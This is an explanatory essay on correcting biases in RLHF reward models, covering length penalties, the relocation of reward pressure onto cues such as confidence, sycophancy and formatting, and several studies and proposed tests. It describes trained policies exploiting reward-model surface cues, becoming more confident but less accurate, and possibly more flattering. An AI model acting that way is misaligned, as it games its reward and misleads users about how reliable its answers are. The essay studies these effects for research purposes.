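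## When removing one cue strengthens another, and how to tell

Wen and colleagues saw several changes in their trained policies' answers but couldn't tell which cues had gained influence. Those cues are easier to identify when only one part of the reward changes. For example, developers who discover that a reward model favors long answers often subtract a length penalty from the reward and retrain the policy. Lamparth and colleagues studied how this affects the cues that developers leave alone. In their experiment, a length penalty made a policy more confident and less accurate. They also proved that tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule out such a result.

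### How the policy responds to an edited reward

If RLHF finds the best possible balance between raising the reward and limiting drift from the starting model, each answer's probability has a simple form:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β is the strength of the penalty on drift. Suppose two answers are equally likely before training and one scores 2 points higher. With β = 1, the trained policy produces the higher-scoring answer about 7.4 (e²) times as often as the other. With β = 2, the ratio is about 2.7 (e).

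To correct for one cue, developers first estimate how strongly the reward depends on it in a fixed set of answers, the audit distribution. They then subtract its contribution:

edited reward = reward − g × length

Here g is the estimated increase in reward per extra unit of length, with the other measured cues held constant. On the same fixed answers, the edited reward no longer depends linearly on length, and its dependence on every other measured cue is unchanged. Developers who check those answers will find that the edit removed the length bias and changed nothing else.

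The policy's answers can still change in other ways. In the formula, the edited reward multiplies each answer's probability by an extra factor of e^(−g × length/β). This makes long answers rarer, along with whatever tends to accompany length in the model's answers. Hedges add words, so hedged answers may be longer on average. If they are, the edit also makes hedging rarer, and the policy sounds more confident even though nobody changed the reward for confidence.

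### A worked example

Suppose we measure the quality, length and confidence of a model's answers, each on a scale where 0 is the starting average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. All three are normally distributed. In the starting model's answers, length has a correlation of 0.2 with quality and −0.5 with confidence, while quality and confidence are unrelated. The reward is quality + length + 0.5 × confidence, and β is 1.

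With these assumptions, training shifts each feature's average by the sum of the reward's weights, each multiplied by the correlation between its own feature and the one being shifted. Average quality rises by 1.2, with 1 × 1 from the reward for quality and 0.2 × 1 from the reward for length. The table shows all the averages after training.

| Reward | Quality | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
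| Original | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Length term removed | 1.0 | −0.05 | 0.5 |

Under the original reward, average confidence doesn't rise, even though confidence is rewarded. The reward for confidence raises it by 0.5, but the reward for length lowers it by 0.5 because longer answers are more hedged. When the length term is removed, confidence rises. Quality also falls, because length was partly a sign of quality.

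If confident answers were longer instead, with a correlation of +0.5, the same edit would lower average confidence from 1.0 to 0.5. So whether a correction strengthens another cue depends on how the cues correlate in the model's own answers. Lamparth and colleagues would count both cases as substitution, because they require only that the average of another surface cue change in either direction. Relocation is narrower because it requires the other cue to get stronger. If a policy's answers become shorter, less confident and slightly worse, the policy has lost quality, but its bias hasn't relocated to confidence.

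The reward's weight on confidence stays at 0.5 throughout, so an experimenter who rewrote answers in a more confident tone and scored them with the reward model would find the same bias before and after the other cue was removed. The growing importance of confidence appears only in what the policy writes.

Some of the loss of quality also comes from weaker training. Removing a term narrowed the spread of scores, so training moves the policy less far from the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues recommend rescaling an edited reward to restore the original spread. In this example, that means multiplying it by about 1.31, which raises average quality to 1.31 and confidence to 0.66. Quality is now higher than under the original reward, and confidence has risen even further. A test that checks only which of two answers scores higher can't detect the rescaling, because multiplying all scores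 by the same number doesn't change their ranking.

### Different outcomes behind the same test scores

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by whether true quality rises or falls and whether any other surface cue moves. In the worked example, changing only the correlations in the starting model's answers can produce every combination, even with the same reward and the same edit. The table shows changes before rescaling.

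| Outcome | Length and quality | Length and confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Contaminated success | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Harmful substitution | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Neutral substitution | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Overcorrection | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proof of the paper's first theorem essentially compares four hypothetical developers who use the same reward model, correction and benchmark but start from different language models. The benchmark scores a fixed set of answers that doesn't depend on any of the four language models, so all four developers get identical results. This holds whether the benchmark measures accuracy, the correlation between reward and length, or anything else about those answers, even if its designers know the true quality of every answer.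 Yet the first developer may get a success, the second a contaminated success, the third a harmful substitution and the fourth an overcorrection.

Adding more answers or tests for more cues to the benchmark doesn't solve the problem, because it would still lack information about the answers that the developer's own model tends to write. RewardBench and RM-Bench have this limitation. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena avoid it by judging a trained policy's answers, but their results mainly show which answers judges prefer, not whether the policy has become more confident or sycophantic.

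The theorem proves only that different outcomes can produce identical scores. A benchmark could still be a useful guide if most starting models had similar correlations. When the fixed answers come from the starting model, developers who know β can also get around the theorem by using the formula to give each answer the weight it would have after training. This lets them estimate the new averages without training anything. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting model rarely writes, because the sample contains few of them.

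The second theorem states that developers can distinguish the outcomes if they measure the average true quality and the average level of each other surface cue in both trained policies' answers. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since changes in those averages define the outcomes, so the theorem is more useful as a list of what to measure. Making these measurements is difficult because developers often lack a measure of true quality and have to decide in advance which cues to track. Averages can also hide changes, because a policy could become more confident when it is wrong and less confident when it is right without changing its average confidence.

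The correction can depend on which answers developers use to estimate it. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that rises with a cue over most of the cue's range but falls as the cue increases where the cue is very low. When they estimated the correction on answers in which the cue averaged zero, it penalized the cue and produced a harmful substitution. On answers where the cue was much lower, the estimated effect changed sign, so the correction rewarded the cue and produced a contaminated success. They warn that a length correction fitted to language models' verdicts may likewise behave differently from one fitted to people's.

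### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To see whether substitution happens in ordinary training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with a Skywork-V2 reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and ran each setting four times for 600 steps. The table compares the policies trained without a penalty with those trained with the 8-point penalty.

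| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and the penalty had no clear effect on how often the policy gave in to the user in a test of sycophancy. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's level, so the changes in both came from the penalty, not from RLHF in general.

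A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called this correction a success. But it is less clear that the pressure on length moved to confidence. Confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15, a large drop for answers that were 17% shorter. The policy could still pick the correct options in MMLU, so it probably hadn't lost much knowledge. Perhaps shorter answers left less room to work out the answer or mention an alternative. If so, most of the harm came from overcorrecting for length, and the slightly more confident wording was incidental.

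The researchers also chose the size of the penalty instead of estimating how much the reward model's scores rose with length. They note that some recent reward models score shorter answers higher because developers balanced the training data for length, citing the Skywork-V2 models. If the reward model in the experiment did the same, the penalty strengthened a bias against long answers instead of removing a bias toward them. The experiment would still show that changing the reward for length can affect confidence and accuracy, but it would be weaker evidence about corrections that match the size of the bias.

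Sycophancy is worth watching as well as confidence, because a penalty on length could favor flattery. In a separate analysis, Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the question. The training experiment didn't clearly show an increase in sycophancy, perhaps because its test measured a different kind, or because a correlation among a model's answers isn't always strong enough to have a noticeable effect.

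### Re-testing published corrections

The researchers reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found that none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed without affecting others. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these came from the researchers' own re-test. Another 12 reported better answers from a trained policy but didn't report the effect on a stated list of other cues. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of the policy's answers. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, even though length corrections seem especially likely to change it.

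This doesn't show that most corrections relocate biases. The 12 works that found an improvement may have reduced one bias without strengthening another, and Lamparth and colleagues set a stricter standard than the original researchers were trying to meet. But readers of those 12 works can't tell what else changed.

One method they re-tested, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), needs no new labels or training. It assumes that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. It estimates the bonus by averaging the scores of answers of similar length, giving more weight to the closest ones, and then subtracts it. Suppose answers of around 400 characters score 2.0 on average and answers of around 1,200 characters score 3.5. If a short answer scores 3.0 and a long one 4.0, subtracting these averages leaves 1.0 for the short answer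 and 0.5 for the long one, so the short answer wins.

The calculation is valid only if long answers are no better than short ones on average. If part of the 1.5 points reflects better content, the correction removes that part too. Huang and colleagues state this assumption, and their results suggest that the method often helps. It raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points and improved length-adjusted results in four combinations of policy and reward model. It also changed the scores of strongly biased reward models more than those of weakly biased ones. For RewardBench, however, they estimated the bonus on the same answers they used to test the corrected scores, so that result is weak evidence of how well the method works on answers from other models.

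Lamparth and colleagues applied the method to five reward models and used each one to pick the best of several answers to the same question. On AlpacaEval, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But that correlation mixes answers to different questions, whereas the reward models were used to compare answers to the same question. Within a question, the four strongest models now scored shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias. On a set of mathematics problems, all five models scored longer answers higher, and in the four strongest this bias had grown.

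Suppose users ask for essays and for the names of capital cities. The essays are long and get high rewards, while the city names are short and get lower rewards. Length and reward are then correlated across all the answers, even if the reward model ignores length when comparing two essays. Subtracting the overall trend penalizes the longer essay for a bias the reward model doesn't have.

The effects on quality were mixed. Length-adjusted win rates fell with two reward models and rose with two others. Accuracy on the mathematics problems dropped by 3.6 points with one reward model. A second correction, which removes a bias from the reward model's internal representation, still improved quality with four of the five reward models. The re-test didn't measure other surface cues, so the failures could be overcorrection or harmful substitution.

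### Correcting several cues at once

If correcting for length alone increases confidence, developers could correct for both. In the worked example, removing both terms leaves a reward that depends only on quality. Average confidence stays at 0, and length rises by only 0.2 because better answers are slightly longer. After rescaling, quality reaches 1.47, compared with 1.2 under the original reward. But this works only because the example has no other surface cues. If the reward also favored references, and references were correlated with length or confidence, removing those two terms could change how often the policy cited sources.

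*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can correct several cues without retraining the reward model. Many reward models turn an answer into a long list of internal numbers and calculate the score as a weighted sum of them. The method changes only these weights. It first finds the pattern in the numbers that goes with each named cue, using both answers that differ naturally and rewrites that change one cue. For example, it compares longer and shorter versions of an answer to find the pattern for length. It then makes the largest adjustment that keeps the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a fixed limit.

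The method ranks the cues in a new set of answers by how strongly the scores vary with each cue and how much adjusting for it would change the scores. This doesn't require knowing which answers are better. Liu and colleagues compared correcting only the highest-ranked cue with correcting several. The table shows the average accuracy gains, in percentage points, for five reward models.

| Test | One cue corrected | Several cues corrected |
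|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 15.7 | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 6.0 | 6.9 |

Correcting several cues gave better results on all three tests, although most of the gain came from the first correction. But these scores can't show whether the biases disappeared. A reward model that penalized elaborate style would do well on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse answer is the more elaborate one, even if it ignored content. The limit on lost accuracy guards against extreme cases, but a moderate overcorrection could still raise the score, and results on the easy pairs would help reveal it.

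In a more relevant test, Liu and colleagues used two language models as policies with the original and the edited versions of one reward model. They tried both picking the best of several answers and full reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers for quality, unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy. The researchers report that verbosity and sycophancy fell while quality stayed about the same. This test comes much closer to what Lamparth and colleagues recommend, because it measures more than one cue in the answers of policies with different starting points.

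It is also some evidence that pressure removed from one cue doesn't have to go somewhere else, since two cues fell together. But the three ratings don't include stated confidence, which rose in the length experiment, and a language model's rating of quality isn't a check of accuracy. An evaluator that favors confident answers might rate them as equally good even if they contained more errors.

### When the training data change

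All these corrections change a finished reward, whereas better labels would change what the reward model learns. This creates another way for a bias to relocate. When a reward model can no longer use length to predict the verdicts, a cue that often accompanies length may become more useful and gain weight. In the worked example, by contrast, the weight on confidence never changed. Lamparth and colleagues trace the idea to research on other kinds of machine learning. One of their examples is a computer vision paper by Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), whose title describes a "whac-a-mole dilemma" in which mitigating one shortcut amplifies others.

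In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) give a possible example involving reward models. They compared the reward model FsfairX with OffsetBias, a version that other researchers had trained further on data designed to reduce several biases. For each feature, they took 200 answers that contained it and made a copy of each with only that feature removed. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each reward model preferred the version with the feature. A value of 50% means the feature has no influence.

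| Feature | FsfairX | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 95.5 | 77.5 |
| Lists | 68.5 | 84.0 |
| Links | 64.5 | 62.0 |
| Affirmative tone | 59.5 | 30.5 |
| Exclamation marks | 28.5 | 38.0 |
| Emojis | 15.0 | 28.0 |

Bold text lost influence and lists gained it, which fits the definition of relocation. The increase for lists is unlikely to be due to chance. A mild preference for an affirmative tone also became a stronger dislike of it. But bold text, links, exclamation marks and emojis all moved closer to 50%, so the new data reduced more of these biases than they increased. The data weren't designed to correct for formatting, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the biases the data were designed to correct. The results therefore can't show that lists gained influence because another cue lost it.

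Another of their experiments suggests that a small number of labels can introduce a cue. They trained a reward model on data from which they had removed all answers with lists, and it was almost indifferent to lists, preferring them in 51% of pairs. After they added pairs in which the answer with a list always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, it preferred lists in 77.5% of pairs. The added pairs taught the preference far more directly than ordinary labels would, because the list was the only difference between the answers. Even so, a small batch of expert labels mixed into a large crowd dataset could add a bias of its own.

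Zhang and colleagues also compared datasets that GPT-4 had judged using different procedures. For AlpacaEval, it gave an overall preference. For UltraFeedback, it scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, and the average decided the preference. In AlpacaEval, 42.8% of preferred answers and 16.8% of rejected ones contained bold text, compared with 3.2% and 2.6% in UltraFeedback. The researchers suggest that separate scores may explain why formatting biases seem weaker in UltraFeedback.

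The difference is less impressive for other features. Preferred answers contained lists about 24% more often than rejected ones in both datasets. Links were rare, but the gap between preferred and rejected answers was larger in UltraFeedback. The datasets also used different requests and answers from different models, so testing whether the more careful procedure reduces the bias would require GPT-4 to judge the same pairs with both procedures.

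### A direct test of better labels

The same principle applies to human labels. Researchers could test this directly by collecting crowd and expert verdicts on the same pairs of answers, training a reward model on each set, and then training the same starting policy with each reward model. They would then measure accuracy and several surface cues in both policies' answers. Researchers have done parts of this test, but Wen and colleagues' patient and casual labels covered different questions, and Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't compare crowd and expert labels.

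The questions should have answers that researchers can check without either group of raters, such as programming problems with thorough tests or science questions with established answers. Both groups should get the same instructions, time and tools, since otherwise the test would again mix the effects of expertise and procedure. A second comparison could give crowdworkers the experts' time and search tools. Because expert labels cost more, developers would also want to know how a small expert dataset compares with a larger crowd dataset that costs the same.

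Researchers would need to make sure both rewards push the policy equally hard. Under the Bradley–Terry model, more consistent labels produce larger score differences. If experts prefer the correct answer in 95% of pairs, the best-fitting score gap between correct and incorrect answers is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 points. If crowdworkers prefer it in 70% of pairs, the gap is about 0.85. With the same β, the policy trained on expert labels would move much further from its starting point, and surface cues might grow for that reason alone. Rescaling the rewards, or comparing the policies after they have moved equally far, would reduce this problem.

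Researchers should measure cues that experts seem likely to favor, such as exact figures, technical terms, references and apparent thoroughness, as well as those that sway non-experts, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. If expert labels remove a bias toward confident tone, wrong answers should sound confident less often, and none of the other cues should become more common in them. If expert labels relocate the bias, wrong answers might sound less confident but contain more figures or references.

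An increase in exact figures isn't a bias by itself. Researchers could train a third policy directly on correctness to see how many figures a policy uses when its training doesn't reward pleasing a rater. If the expert-trained policy uses more, they can check whether the extra figures are correct and relevant. They can also add figures to answers without improving them, as in the summer example, and test whether the reward model trained on expert labels raises its scores more than the other reward model does. This test would distinguish a change in what the reward model rewards from a change that appears only in the policy's answers.

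The test would need several training runs and at least two starting models, since the effect of a reward depends on how cues correlate in the starting model's answers. Crowd and expert raters who had no part in the labeling should then judge the final answers with and without a time limit. Their false positive rates would show whether errors by the policy trained on expert labels are harder to catch, and whether this holds only under time pressure.

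Expert labels might also need to represent more than one professional view. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same AI responses using a shared rubric. Their agreement was low, at 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and interviews showed that they differed because of incompatible clinical approaches, not carelessness. A reward model trained on their combined labels might learn a compromise that none of them would endorse, or it might rely on whatever surface features their preferred answers shared. Researchers could check for reliance on surface features by training a separate reward model on each expert's labels and comparing which cues each model relies on.
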